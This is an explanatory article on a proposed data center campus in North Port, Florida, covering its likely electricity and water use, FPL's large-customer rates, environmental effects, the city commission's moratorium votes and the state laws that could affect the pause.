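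Nobody whose job is to protect wetlands or wildlife gave a presentation. City staff said they had invited environmental regulators and regional environmental consultants, who either couldn't attend or didn't respond, Doleatto reported. Two of the three presenters, the electric company FPL and an industry group, stood to gain from new data centers. That doesn't make their figures wrong, and anyone can check FPL's rates, but residents had no independent expert to address several of their main objections.

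Much of the workshop also dealt with data centers in general. The company's filing is the better source on this campus, though it covers water and wetlands in far more detail than electricity.

### Fifty megawatts and every home in the city

Commissioner David Duval said at the hearing that the project would use an estimated 50 megawatts (MW), roughly enough to power every home in North Port. Suncoast Searchlight reported the estimate without giving a basis for it, and the application papers do not include a definite figure for the project's power demand.

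Fifty megawatts equals the average demand of about 36,500 homes. Florida utilities often describe a typical household as one that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, as *PSC Approves FPL Rate Schedule Increase* (2025) does in reporting FPL's new rates. A month has about 730 hours, so that household draws an average of 1.37 kilowatts, and dividing 50,000 kilowatts by 1.37 gives the number of homes.

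North Port has just over 100,000 residents, or about 40,000 households at two and a half people per home, which is close to the national average. The campus would use as much electricity as nine-tenths of those homes, so Duval's comparison is fairly accurate. It would be less accurate if local homes used more than 1,000 kilowatt-hours each. At 1,200, the campus would use as much electricity as about 30,000 homes.

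The comparison works for electricity used over a year, but not for demand on a hot afternoon. A house running its air conditioning can draw several times its average power, while a data center's load stays fairly steady. All the homes in North Port together would need much more than 50 MW at their peak.

The 50 MW figure is much less certain. In Fort Meade, a small city in central Florida, the developer Stonebridge wants to build a 200-acre data center that would need 1,200 MW, according to WUSF's *Fort Meade is one step closer to building Florida's first hysperscale AI* (2026). That is 6 MW an acre, while 50 MW on North Port's 112 acres would be less than half a megawatt an acre. At Fort Meade's density, the North Port campus would need about 670 MW.

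It probably won't be that dense, since a fifth of the site is for ponds and part of the floor space is for offices. But 50 MW looks modest for seven buildings of this size, and a tenant with AI servers might want much more. North Port has no known tenant, and neither did the Fort Meade project when WUSF reported on it in April. Until a tenant commits, even the company may not know the final load. The calculations below use 50 MW because it is the only public estimate, and most of them would double if the true load were 100 MW.

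### Would other customers pay for it?

Gigi Lookoff, the mother who dries her family's clothes outside to save money, wanted the city to stop the project partly to keep electric bills down. She feared that FPL would build power plants and lines for a data center and charge its other customers for some of the cost.

FPL's answer is a set of special terms for very large customers. Engineers first do a system study to work out whether FPL can serve the project, what a connection would cost and when it could be ready. The prospective customer pays for the study, which generally takes six to nine months, and may also have to help pay for new lines and other equipment. A customer that goes ahead signs a contract for at least 20 years.

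The most important term is the incremental generation charge. FPL's president, Scott Bores, said in an interview the company published in January (FPL, 2026) that this charge makes a large customer pay for all of the new power generation its project needs. He said, "The cost-causer (in this case, the data center) should foot the bill."

FPL also sets a minimum bill because it has to maintain capacity whether or not the customer uses it. The demand charge applies to at least 70 percent of the contracted load, according to slides by FPL (2026) for a county commission. A campus that signed up for 50 MW and used only 20 MW would still pay the demand charge on 35 MW and the generation charge in full. A customer that left early would owe an exit fee based on the generation charges for the rest of the 20-year term.

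FPL has set a fixed generation charge of $11.67 per kilowatt for three zones on Florida's east coast. Elsewhere, it calculates the charge for each project. If the east coast price applied in North Port, a 50 MW campus would pay about $580,000 a month, or $7 million a year and $140 million over 20 years.

The customer must also provide collateral, according to another slide in the same presentation (FPL, 2026). A company with a credit rating of BBB or better must cover five years of generation charges, about $35 million in this example, while one with a weaker rating must cover ten years, or $70 million. North Port Holdings 300 bought dozens of parcels in the county for $1.74 million, so it would probably need a much richer tenant or backer before FPL would reserve power for it. The filing doesn't show whether the company has started FPL's review.

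The terms do have gaps, including one at about 50 MW, where this project may fall. FPL's first slide applies them to loads of "50 MW or higher" and the other to loads "in excess of 50 MW," so it is unclear whether they cover a campus of exactly 50 MW. Below that size, a data center can apparently use an older and cheaper rate. Green (2025), in *Key decisions loom in Florida Power and Light's historic bid*, explained that FPL first planned to close the older rate to all data centers but agreed in a settlement to leave it open to those under 50 MW. Green estimated that these smaller data centers could save more than half of their base bills compared with the original plan. A developer whose project needs about 50 MW therefore has a clear financial reason to request slightly less.

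The customer's load factor, its average load divided by its peak, must also be at least 85 percent. As the slides are worded, the terms would not apply to a campus with a 60 MW peak and a 48 MW average, because its load factor would be 80 percent. A new data center might well run below 85 percent while its tenants were still moving in, although FPL's rules mention a ramp-up period.

Green writes for the Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group that often criticizes utilities, and published the analysis before the Florida Public Service Commission, which regulates electric rates, approved the settlement in November 2025. FPL's 2026 slides still show the 50 MW threshold and the 70 percent minimum. FPL had originally proposed a 90 percent minimum.

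Green also reported that the Office of Public Counsel, which represents the public in rate cases, called the settlement "disproportionately favorable" to corporate interests. FPL described the groups that signed it as diverse. They included Walmart, several gas station chains and an association of industrial power users. The Florida Public Service Commission's *Petition for rate increase by Florida Power & Light Company* (2026) records that three advocacy groups appealed an order in the case to the Florida Supreme Court in May 2026. The terms could therefore still change.

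FPL's customers also have little experience of these protections in practice. Bores said in January that large data centers "haven't quite made it to Florida yet." Later that month, T&D World's *CEO* (2026) reported that FPL had received more than 50 inquiries and expected to announce its first large-load deals this year. FPL's parent company, NextEra Energy, wants at least 15 gigawatts of new generation for data centers in service by 2035. FPL has a strong interest in persuading the public that this growth will be harmless.

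A single 50 MW campus, though, could have only a small effect on a household's bill. FPL serves nearly 12 million people, so if other customers had to pay the entire $580,000 monthly generation charge from the example above, it would cost about five cents a month per person. The dispute over the minimum bill involves even less money at this scale. For a project in North Port's part of the state, the demand charge is $4.08 per kilowatt, so cutting the minimum from 90 to 70 percent would expose other customers to at most about $41,000 a month.

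The argument that data centers will raise electric bills is much stronger if dozens of projects arrive together, as the inquiries to FPL suggest they might. Those inquiries total fifteen gigawatts, 300 times the estimated load in North Port. At that scale, a mistake in the rates could noticeably raise a household's bill. The Public Service Commission would be the right place to fix it, since a city doesn't set FPL's rates.

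FPL's *Florida planned ahead on data centers* welcomes a 2026 state law that, in line with FPL's own terms, requires all regulated utilities to make large data centers bear the cost of their service. In *Public comment of Dr. Mark McNees*, McNees told regulators that the law lets them approve minimum demand charges, financial guarantees and charges for new generation. But the law defines a large data center as one with a peak load of at least 50 MW, so a slightly smaller campus could fall outside both the law's definition and FPL's special rate.

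### Water for people and water for cooling

One caller to the August hearing said data centers "drain millions of gallons of local water." In July, Brutus (2026) reported in *Water supply concerns remain top hindrance for AI data centers* that an expert at Florida Atlantic University sees the water supply as the main obstacle to AI data centers.

The company's estimate of water use in North Port is much lower than many residents feared. Its water analysis gives an average demand of 15,500 gallons a day, a maximum of 23,250 gallons a day and a peak-hour flow of about 43 gallons a minute. The regional water authority allocates 2.9 million gallons a day to North Port, so the campus would use about 0.5 percent of the allocation on an average day and 0.8 percent on the busiest day.

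But these figures may not reflect how much water a working data center would use. The analysis lists them as demand for potable (drinking-quality) water and doesn't specify whether they include cooling. Doleatto noted that the analysis also doesn't clearly identify a cooling technology.

The company's engineers probably estimated the water for sinks, toilets and similar uses rather than for cooling. The daily maximum is exactly one and a half times the average, and the peak-hour flow is almost exactly four times the average. Engineers often use fixed multipliers like these to size the pipes for ordinary buildings. Cooling demand would depend on the weather and the load on the servers, so it would be unlikely to produce such round ratios.

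The estimate is high for that purpose. If about 180 people worked there, as typical data center staffing suggests, 15,500 gallons a day would be 86 gallons per worker, roughly what an American uses at home, including showers and laundry. The engineers may have based the estimate on floor space or expected more employees. It could also include a little water for equipment.

Cooling can change the total greatly, because evaporating water is a cheap way to remove the servers' heat. In an evaporative system, warm water passes through a tower where some of it evaporates and carries heat into the air, and the operator has to replace the lost water. Evaporating one liter removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a system that relied entirely on evaporation would need about 1.5 liters for each kilowatt-hour, and somewhat more in practice because operators also flush out water in which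 minerals have built up.

In a closed-loop system, the same water circulates through sealed pipes, and fans or refrigeration equipment release its heat into the outside air. If no part of the system relies on evaporation, it needs very little new water after the first filling.

A simple formula gives the daily demand in gallons: multiply the load in kilowatts by 24 hours and by the liters of water per kilowatt-hour, then divide by 3.785, the number of liters in a gallon. At full load, 50 MW and one liter per kilowatt-hour would give:

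50,000 × 24 × 1 ÷ 3.785 = about 317,000 gallons a day

This figure is an illustration, not a forecast, because the load and the cooling method are unknown. It would be about 11 percent of North Port's regional allocation and 20 times the company's estimate. The table below lists cooling systems, from one that evaporates almost no water to one that relies entirely on evaporation.

| Liters per kilowatt-hour (assumed) | Gallons a day at 50 MW | Share of the 2.9 million allocation |
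|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 63,000 | 2% |
| 1 | 317,000 | 11% |
| 1.5 | 476,000 | 16% |

The first row nearly matches the company's 15,500 gallons, so if that figure includes cooling, the campus would need a system that uses hardly any water. A closed loop could do this, and the company could remove much of the doubt by saying it will use one and accepting a limit on its water use.

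A promise of "closed-loop cooling" wouldn't guarantee low water use, because the pipes that run past the servers can form a closed loop while a separate tower outside evaporates water to cool them. A limit on total gallons from every source would be more useful to the city. It would also cover wells and reclaimed wastewater, which an estimate of potable water leaves out.

The caller's "millions of gallons" is correct for a year's use by either estimate, but not for a day's. Even if a 50 MW campus removed all its heat by evaporating water, it would use less than half a million gallons a day, or about 174 million a year. The company estimates 5.7 million gallons a year, which would hardly affect the city's supply.

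The percentages are shares of North Port's allocation, the amount of water the city can take. The published account of the workshop doesn't give the amount left unused. If the city already uses nearly all of its allocation in dry months, an extra 11 percent would be a serious problem. But 2.9 million gallons a day is only about 29 gallons per resident, too little for a city to live on, so North Port presumably has other sources or many homes with private wells. If so, the campus's share of all the water used in the city would be lower than the table suggests.

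Residents had good reason to raise drought. The water authority told the workshop that a modified Phase III "extreme" water-shortage order for the region had been extended through October 1. The order is weak evidence about this campus, which couldn't open until long after that date, but it shows that the region's supply can run short. During a drought, a data center with evaporative cooling can't cut its water use as easily as households can cut lawn watering, because its servers still produce heat, and it may need the most water in hot weather. The workshop didn't establish whether North Port's utility could supply the cooling water during a drought.

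Cooling a data center with fans and refrigeration instead of evaporation saves water but generally uses more electricity, especially in Florida's heat, and large banks of outdoor fans can be loud. If the city required a system that used almost no water, it might get a campus that drew more power and made more noise. It would make sense to write the rules for water, electricity and noise together.

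### Noise, generators and exhaust

Doleatto reported that residents warned of continuous noise from cooling equipment, transformers and backup generators, and of diesel exhaust near homes and schools. Some also mentioned light pollution. There is less evidence on these points than on water or power. The local coverage includes no sound study or emissions estimate for the campus, no measurements from a comparable data center, and no details on how many generators the company would install or which fuel they would burn.

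The noise objection is plausible, because data centers run all night, when other sounds fade. Whether the noise would be a nuisance depends largely on distance. Over open ground, sound from a single machine drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. As an illustration, a bank of fans that measured 75 decibels at 50 feet would measure about 55 at 500 feet and 47 at 1,200 feet. The company must invite landowners within 1,200 feet to its neighborhood meeting. Ten such banks would add 10 decibels, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud. Walls, trees and the direction of the fans would change the result.

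The site's location helps the company on noise, because the area is sparsely populated and Interstate 75 already makes traffic noise to the south. But AC-6 requires a side setback of only 10 feet, which might be far too small for a wall of fans even if it is enough for a warehouse.

The company's plan for Deep Park includes 107 acres of housing, and those residents might live closer to the cooling equipment than anyone who spoke in August. A developer who hopes to sell or rent homes beside the campus has some incentive to limit its noise, but that incentive disappears if the company sells the data center land first or never builds the homes.

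A useful study would predict the sound at the property line and at the nearest homes, both on a normal night and with every generator running. It should cover low-pitched hum as well as overall loudness, since the usual decibel scale gives less weight to low sounds. The city could then set a limit and measure the noise after the campus opened.

The caller who complained about "polluting generators" seemed to imagine them running all the time. The planned substation suggests that the campus would normally take its power from the grid. Backup generators run during outages and short tests, so their exhaust would be an occasional problem, though potentially a large one.

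Diesel generators burn roughly 70 gallons of fuel for each megawatt-hour they produce. If the campus tested 50 MW of generators at full power for half an hour a month, they would burn about 21,000 gallons a year. In an outage, they would burn about 84,000 gallons a day. These rough estimates assume diesel and a full load, and the company may choose something else.

The worst case in North Port would be a hurricane that cut power for several days. All the generators would run at once, and neighbors without air conditioning might have their windows open. A city can address some of this through rules on generator placement, exhaust stack height and pollution controls, and it can restrict testing to daytime hours. The commissioners would have to write such rules or find them elsewhere in the city's code.

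### Wetlands, tortoises and scrub jays

The filing is most specific about the land. The company's consultant found six wetlands totaling about 4.34 acres and two ditch areas, totaling about 1.47 acres, that also count as surface water. The project would affect all of these and destroy about 4.14 acres of wetland, roughly 95 percent of the total.

That is under 4 percent of the 112-acre site. The consultant says past disturbance and invasive plants have reduced the wetlands' ecological value. This may well be right, since ditches already cross the property. But the consultant prepared the assessment for the applicant, and the city has not published an independent study to compare with it.

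The company proposes to make up for the loss by buying credits from the Myakka Mitigation Bank. A mitigation bank restores or protects wetlands in one place and sells credits to developers who destroy them in another. A large, well-managed wetland can support more wildlife than several small, damaged ones between buildings. But the benefit is away from the site, and the frogs and wading birds that use the existing wetlands don't necessarily move there.

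The consultant's judgment also affects the price. Florida regulators score a wetland's condition and multiply the score by the area lost. If these wetlands scored 0.4 out of 1, the loss of 4.14 acres would count as about 1.7 units. At 0.7, it would count as 2.9, and the company would need to buy more credits. A consultant who works for a developer may score a site honestly, and state or regional regulators can check the scores, but the effect on the price is a good reason to want an independent review. No environmental regulators attended the September workshop, so residents couldn't ask them about this there.

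Residents were also concerned about Myakkahatchee Creek and the Myakka River watershed. The 22.5 acres of stormwater ponds would hold back rain that runs off roofs and pavement and let some of the pollution settle. They would cover more than five times the area of the lost wetlands but wouldn't provide the same habitat. Whether they protected the creek would depend on their design, which city staff have not yet fully reviewed.

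The consultant identified several burrows that gopher tortoises may occupy. The tortoises are protected in Florida, and other animals shelter in their burrows. The consultant recommends surveying all suitable habitat within the 90 days before construction or land clearing. If the survey finds tortoises in or near the area, the company would need a state permit to relocate them. Relocation is a normal part of building on tortoise habitat in Florida, so the burrows are unlikely to stop the project, though they could delay it or add to its cost.

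The assessment also covers other protected species that might use the property or land nearby, including sandhill cranes, burrowing owls, wood storks, bonneted bats and eastern indigo snakes. The consultant saw none of them during fieldwork, but this is only modest evidence that they don't use the site. A short survey can easily miss them because bats fly at night, indigo snakes spend much of their time underground, and birds may visit only in certain seasons.

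In Bookstein's recording, Lori Lynch told the commissioners, "We have scrub jays." The Florida scrub jay lives in low, sandy oak scrub. Doleatto's account of the assessment doesn't mention the bird. Lynch may have been speaking of the wider area, and she gave no evidence that scrub jays live on this property. A survey by a biologist who doesn't work for the applicant could establish fairly cheaply whether they do.

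Rules that apply only to data centers would do little for these animals unless the city also protected their habitat, because building a warehouse on the same land could fill the same wetlands and displace the same tortoises.

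## The moratorium ordinance, from the July debate to the final vote

The commissioners first debated a moratorium on July 21. They had no figures on water or wetlands, and the city's development code had no standards for data centers. The city had one application, from North Port Holdings 300 LLC, that the public couldn't see. After more than two hours of discussion, all five commissioners voted to schedule an 18-month moratorium for debate and a vote as soon as the law allowed. Lechtenstein reported that it was to cover all data center applications and approvals, including any application the city already had.

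The July vote didn't pause anything, so staff went on checking the company's application.

### Six months or eighteen

Commissioner Demetrius Petrow argued for an 18-month moratorium. According to WGCU, he said the city needed the time to refine its code, and the commissioners needed it to learn enough about data centers to propose rules. Vice Mayor Barbara Langdon preferred six months. She wanted the city to urgently define large and hyperscale data centers, but worried that a careless law would keep out projects that could do "amazingly wonderful things" for residents.

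Both of them wanted new rules and disagreed mainly about how long the city would need to write them. North Port took about nine years to rewrite its whole development code, which is a reason to doubt a six-month schedule. Rules for one land use are a much smaller job, though, and a short deadline would have put pressure on the city to finish them. Six months is also about the minimum the AI Now Institute recommends for a pause, while Sarasota County and Lakeland each chose a year.

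If a six-month pause ran out before the rules were ready, the commission would need another ordinance, with two more votes, to extend it. An 18-month pause would avoid that problem, but the commission might leave it in place after the rules were finished, making landowners wait unnecessarily. Repealing it early would also take two votes.

Langdon then proposed an amendment calling for a public workshop. She wanted the city to use the workshop to update the noise ordinance to cover the sounds of a typical data center and to consider staff suggestions for the development code. She wanted the changes to take effect around January 2027, roughly six months later, the same length as the pause she preferred.

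Commissioner Phil Stokes objected that the commissioners could only guess at the effects until the applicant gave them specifics. "What the heck are they really thinking they're gonna build here?" he asked. The amendment passed 3-2, with Stokes and Petrow against it.

Stokes was right that some rules depend on the technology. It would be hard to set a sensible limit on cooling water without knowing how operators cool their servers and what the alternatives cost. But a city can limit noise at the property line without knowing anything about a particular campus, and rules it wrote for one project might not suit the next. Langdon's approach made more sense for permanent rules, and Stokes's for judging this application.

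The workshop was less ambitious than Langdon's proposal. In its August announcement, the City of North Port described short presentations, each followed by questions from the commissioners, and asked residents to fill out a survey to help choose the topics. City Manager Jerome Fletcher said the session would "guide future discussions." The workshop took place on September 3, after the commission's first vote on the moratorium, and the commissioners did not adopt a noise limit or a definition there.

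The last dispute in July was over how soon to meet on the ordinance. Stokes moved to have staff schedule a meeting "as soon as possible" in August, and only Langdon voted no. She saw no value in rushing the staff or the city attorney because, she said, "the moratorium is already retroactive."

Her reasoning was sound under the terms the commission had just approved. If the pause covered applications already filed, developers would gain nothing by rushing to file before it began. The main danger in waiting was that staff might approve the campus first, because a city can delay a pending application much more easily than it can revoke an approval. But the application was one day old, and staff would soon find it incomplete, so approval that summer was very unlikely.

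Stokes got the August meeting he wanted. The city scheduled it for August 31, and the vote came after midnight, on September 1.

### What the ordinance would freeze

The version that passed its first vote would stop the city from taking new data center applications for 18 months and from giving final approval to the one it already had. The ordinance exempts some property affected by recent hurricanes, but City Attorney Michael Fuino could not tell the commissioners whether the company's land qualified.

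The local reports don't quote the ordinance's definition of a data center, which determines what the moratorium covers. A definition with no minimum size could cover a hospital's server room or a telephone company's equipment building, which hardly anyone in North Port had complained about. Langdon warned of that kind of accident in July. A definition that used the state's 50-megawatt threshold could miss the campus that prompted the moratorium, because the only public estimate of its load is exactly 50 megawatts and the application gives no firm figure. Floor space would be easier to check. Groton, Connecticut, set the threshold for its pause at 5,000 square feet, and the North Port campus would be about 180 times that size.

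The definition would also affect the rest of the company's plans. The campus needs an electrical substation, which North Port Holdings 300 intends to submit for approval separately. If the ordinance treats the substation as part of a data center, that submission would be a new application, and the city couldn't accept it during the pause. Staff could then finish reviewing the buildings while the company had no way to seek approval for their power supply. It's also unclear whether the pause would cover the homes and shops in Deep Park, the company's larger plan, because the concept plan for them includes a data center.

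### What happens to the pending application

The pending application would go through nearly all of the normal process. Staff would first check whether the revised plans were complete, and the company could supply anything missing. Once the plans were complete, city departments would begin the technical review, and the company could correct any problems they found. The code administrator would normally then approve plans that met the code, but under the moratorium would have to withhold approval until the pause ended.

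Suncoast Searchlight described this as an "exception" for the project, and Bookstein called it a "carve-out." Both terms are accurate for the review, because the company could keep working with staff while other developers couldn't even apply. But they could mislead readers about approval. Doleatto reported, and repeated after the workshop, that the city couldn't approve the campus during the moratorium. Bookstein's report supports this, since it says the developer would have to meet tougher rules before final approval. A full exemption would have let staff approve the plans before the city had written any such rules.

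The compromise also weakened Langdon's argument against hurrying. In July, the commissioners had talked about treating every application alike, regardless of filing date. By August, an application already on file had an advantage over one that arrived after the pause began. The ordinance couldn't become law until the second vote, 22 days after the August 31 meeting, so another developer had time to file. The reports don't explain whether a second application would have been treated like the first.

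Time limits could cause a larger problem. An early draft of North Port's code described a state deadline that gave staff 120 days to decide on an application after the city found it complete. If staff had found an application complete on December 1, 2026, the deadline would have been March 31, 2027, about a year before the end of a moratorium adopted in September. The code also allows holds totaling up to 180 days, but even the full 180 would extend the deadline only to late September 2027.

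Staff would then have finished plans that they could not approve. The company might agree to more time, especially if it still had no tenant. If it refused, staff could miss the deadline or deny the application. Doleatto mentioned only approvals when describing the terms, so it is unclear whether the ordinance would allow a denial during the pause. Denying plans that met every written standard would look much like the outright stop that Fuino had advised against.

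### Fuino, Stokes and Petrow

Fuino told the commissioners that halting the application completely could lead to a long, expensive lawsuit that the city would struggle to win. Suncoast Searchlight linked this risk to the company resubmitting its plans minutes into the meeting. In Doleatto's account, the timing matters less, because the company would have had its usual chance to fix deficiencies even if it had filed a day later, provided it met the city's deadline.

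His advice explains why the commission separated review from approval. The company could still correct its plans, and the city would avoid a final decision under rules it considered inadequate. The compromise is easier to defend than a complete halt, but the city still risks a lawsuit because the company would have to wait up to 18 months for permission to build.

Stokes supported this approach. He wanted the moratorium to apply to the campus and staff to keep reviewing it. "In good conscience, I can't stand by and support this project moving forward," he said, unless the city had regulations on how the company built it.

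Continued review also fits his complaint in July about the lack of specifics, since a company that wants approval has to answer the staff's questions. The August 31 filing partly supports this, since it included details on drinking water and wetlands. But staff can insist only on what the code requires, and the code has no provisions written for data centers. So the review may never reveal the two facts that would help the commissioners most, the cooling system and the electrical load.

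Stokes's position also depends on the new rules applying to this campus. Bookstein reported that the city planned to use the 18 months to write stricter rules, and that the developer would have to follow them. But the company filed its application before the city had drafted any of those rules, and the first vote didn't settle whether later rules could bind it. If they couldn't, the moratorium would only delay the campus by 18 months, and staff would then judge it by the old code.

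Petrow wanted a complete stop, with no processing or review during the pause, but the local reports give little of his reasoning. One argument for his position is that a company that spends a year and a half satisfying the city's engineers will have a stronger legal and political claim to approval. If review continued, staff would also spend many hours checking plans against standards that the commission meant to replace.

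It would also invite the lawsuit that Fuino expected to be hard to win. If a court struck down the moratorium, the city would have to review the campus under its existing code and might have a legal bill as well. Given the attorney's advice, the compromise was the better choice. Voting no to seek a stricter ordinance was also risky, because if two more commissioners had joined Petrow, the measure would have failed and North Port would have had no moratorium to strengthen.

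The table gives each commissioner's position in the three divided votes.

| Commissioner | Langdon's workshop, July 21 | Stokes's August meeting, July 21 | Moratorium, first vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pete Emrich | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Barbara Langdon | Yes | No | Yes |
| David Duval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demetrius Petrow | No | Yes | No |
| Phil Stokes | No | Yes | Yes |

Emrich and Duval were on the winning side of every vote. Stokes and Petrow both opposed the workshop in July but disagreed in August about the pending application. Langdon, who had wanted a shorter pause and a slower start, accepted 18 months.

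The reports contain little about why Emrich voted as he did. Duval was openly uneasy about voting before Fuino had worked out whether the hurricane exemption covered the site, but voted yes. He may have expected an answer before the final vote.

### The three matters postponed to September 8

The commission also postponed three related items from August 31 to September 8: the drafting of land-use rules for data centers, a process for telling commissioners about nondisclosure agreements, and a review of administrative approval.

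The outcome of all three items is unclear. The City of North Port's data center page lists no meeting for that day. Doleatto's article two days later covered the workshop and the coming final vote but mentioned no decision on these items. The commission may have postponed them again. It may also have discussed them in general terms, in a meeting the city didn't count as being about data centers. That is plausible for nondisclosure agreements and administrative approval because both affect other kinds of development.

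Drafting new rules was the most important part of the moratorium, because Florida courts expect a city that pauses development to be working on them. The subjects on the commissioners' list were water and electricity use, noise, emergency services, environmental protection and infrastructure. Emergency services had received less attention than the others. Robin San Vicente, a resident, raised the subject in July because she worried about how much a data center would demand from the city's services if something went wrong there.

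Eighteen months is a reasonable but not generous time for this work. Staff would have to research the subjects, probably with outside engineers for noise and cooling, and write a draft. The public could then comment, and the commission would have to vote twice. A city that waited until the second year to begin could easily run out of time.

Administrative approval most directly affected who would decide whether a data center could be built. If the commission left the process unchanged, staff could again approve the campus as soon as the moratorium ended. Requiring a public vote on data centers would bring at least future projects before elected officials. The commission could probably make that change sooner than it could adopt the full set of rules, because it would not have to settle any technical questions about noise or water first.

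A commission vote has its own disadvantages. After a hearing like the one on August 31, commissioners might find it hard to approve any data center, even one that met every standard. The city could compromise by leaving small facilities to staff and sending large ones to the commission, but it would again have to define "large."

The nondisclosure item was narrower. It concerned telling the commissioners about confidentiality agreements, which wouldn't necessarily inform the public. In July, the commissioners had debated for two hours without naming the project or the developer. The item could still have helped, because a commissioner who knows that staff have promised a company secrecy can at least ask why and for how long.

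### The final vote on September 22

The city scheduled the second and final hearing for 6 p.m. on Tuesday, September 22. The commission reached the subject around 9 p.m., if the recording began on time.

The available sources do not show whether the commissioners adopted the ordinance. The city's page, where the city says it posts status updates on the moratorium, lists no vote count, amendment or effective date. The articles by Suncoast Searchlight, Bookstein and Doleatto all came out before the meeting.

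The 4-1 vote in August was not final, because commissioners can adopt, change, postpone or reject an ordinance at its second reading. They had some reason to reconsider this one, because Duval still needed an answer about the hurricane exemption and Petrow had another chance to argue for a complete stop. They had also heard from the electric utility and the water authority since the first vote.

The same page describes the city as still waiting for the company to complete its application. That is equally consistent with the August version of the moratorium and with no moratorium at all. It fits poorly with the complete stop that Petrow wanted, since staff would then have no reason to wait for corrections. This is weak evidence, though, because the city may have written the passage before September 22 and never updated it.

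The start and end dates are also unconfirmed. Under Florida law, a city ordinance takes effect ten days after it passes unless the ordinance sets another date. If the commission adopted the moratorium on September 22 and it took effect ten days later, it would run from October 2, 2026, to April 2, 2028. If it took effect immediately, as Lakeland's did, it would end on March 22, 2028. Postponing the vote would delay both the start and the end.

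### After September

In mid-November, the city's page still listed September 22 as the latest meeting. It didn't mention any new data center rules, a lawsuit over the moratorium or a change in the commission's membership. Any of these could have happened without appearing there, since the page also left out the result of the September meeting.

Langdon's suggested target for new rules, January 2027, was then about two months away. A city planning to meet it would normally have had a draft ready for public hearings by that point, but the page didn't list one. The commission may not have accepted her date, however. Her amendment led to a workshop, and an 18-month moratorium would give the city until spring 2028.

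North Port Holdings 300's practical position had changed little since the summer. The city said the company's application was still incomplete, so staff could not have approved it that fall with or without a moratorium. The pause would delay the company only once its plans were complete and had passed the technical review.

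## Three Florida laws that could decide whether the pause holds

Even if the commission adopted the moratorium on September 22, a court could strike it down or make the city pay for it. The City of North Port lists three relevant state laws on its data center page. SB 180, from 2025, restricts new local limits on development after the 2024 hurricanes and is the main threat to the pause. SB 484, from 2026, preserves local control over large data centers and gives the city its best defense against a challenge under SB 180. The Bert Harris Act lets landowners seek compensation when a government burdens their property too heavily, so it is a greater risk to the city's budget than to the pause.

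### What SB 180 forbids

Most of SB 180 deals with emergency management, including shelters, storm debris and construction cranes. The limits that matter most to North Port are in section 28 of the law, the Florida Legislature's *Chapter 2025-190* (2025). They apply to every county in the federal disaster declarations for hurricanes Debby, Helene and Milton, and to every city in those counties. All 67 Florida counties were in at least one declaration, according to the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), filed by 1000 Friends of Florida, a group that advocates for local planning.

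Section 28 bars a city from adopting a moratorium on building or rebuilding on property damaged by the three hurricanes. It also bars "more restrictive or burdensome" changes to the city's comprehensive plan, its development regulations or its procedures for approving site plans and permits. This second ban applies whether or not a storm damaged the property, so it covers undeveloped land too.

Both prohibitions apply retroactively from August 1, 2024, and last until October 1, 2027. A city may not propose such measures, and any it adopts are void from the start.

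Section 18 sets similar limits after each new hurricane. Its ban on moratoriums is much broader.

| | After the 2024 hurricanes (section 28) | After a new hurricane (section 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Every Florida county and its cities | Disaster-declared counties within 100 miles of the hurricane's track, and their cities |
| Ban on moratoriums | Only for property the storms damaged | For any property |
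| How long it lasts | Until October 1, 2027 | One year from landfall |
| Who may sue | Residents and local business owners | Anyone |

A new hurricane probably wouldn't cancel a moratorium already in force, because section 18 forbids only proposing or adopting one. But the storm could stop North Port for another year from extending the pause or tightening its rules.

### How a lawsuit would work

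North Port Holdings 300 has a New York mailing address, and the city might dispute whether owning land makes it "the owner of a business" in North Port. Even if the city won that dispute, any sympathetic resident or local business owner could sue instead.

A plaintiff whose complaint shows a violation of section 28 gets a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends the measure while the case continues. In most lawsuits, a plaintiff has to prove much more to get one, including harm that money couldn't repair. A plaintiff who wins also recovers attorney fees from the city, but the city can't recover fees under section 28 if it wins.

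The city can avoid paying fees if it drops the measure after receiving written notice of a violation. It has 14 days to withdraw a proposed measure. If it has already adopted the measure, it has 14 days to announce a repeal and another 14 to complete it. This gives a cautious city a strong reason to give in before a judge rules. Busch (2026) wrote in *Local community planning has a double standard in Florida* that some local governments had already dropped planning changes to avoid legal trouble. Busch works for 1000 Friends of Florida, which is suing over the law.

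### The hurricane clause on page six

North Port's ordinance includes a clause on page six to comply with SB 180. The clause exempts construction, reconstruction and redevelopment on any property "impacted by" hurricanes Debby, Helene or Milton, Suncoast Searchlight reported. Commissioner David Duval asked City Attorney Michael Fuino whether the exemption covered the pending application, and Fuino said he did not know. "How can we vote on this moratorium and not know whether this exemption applies?" Duval asked.

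If the clause covers the site, the moratorium doesn't apply to the campus that prompted it. Staff could approve the campus's plans during the pause while the city turned away plans from other applicants.

The company could reasonably argue that its land is exempt if the ordinance uses the word "impacted." SB 180 protects only "damaged" property, which is narrower. Hurricane Milton came ashore in Sarasota County in October 2024, so almost any land in North Port could count as impacted if wind, rain or a few fallen trees were enough. SB 180 also uses "impacted" broadly, applying the term "impacted local government" to entire counties and cities near a hurricane's track. But a judge would probably hesitate to read the clause so broadly, because it would exempt nearly the whole city from the moratorium.

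If "impacted" means physically damaged, the campus probably falls under the moratorium. The site is mostly green space, and the company's consultant blamed past disturbance and invasive plants for the poor condition of the site's wetlands. Published accounts of the application mention no hurricane damage. The company could still try to prove some, perhaps with photographs of flooding or fallen trees, because both SB 180 and the clause refer to "construction" as well as rebuilding.

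The city commissioners could have removed much of this doubt in the three weeks between the two votes by copying the word "damaged" from the state law, saying what evidence an owner needs, and naming an official to decide.

### Whether the clause is enough

The clause deals only with SB 180's ban on moratoriums for storm-damaged property. It doesn't affect the wider bar on more burdensome rules and procedures, which also applies to undamaged land. The city could therefore lose the case under that wider bar even if it wins the argument over page six.

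The city's best defense is the wording of section 28. The Legislature limited its specific rule for moratoriums to damaged property. If the wider bar also covered moratoriums, that limit would be pointless, and judges try not to read a law so that some of its words are useless. The Legislature also knew how to write a broader ban, since section 18 forbids moratoriums on "any property."

The company could reply that the label doesn't matter. Before the moratorium, staff could approve a site plan that met the code. During it, they would have to withhold approval for up to 18 months, which looks like a more burdensome approval procedure.

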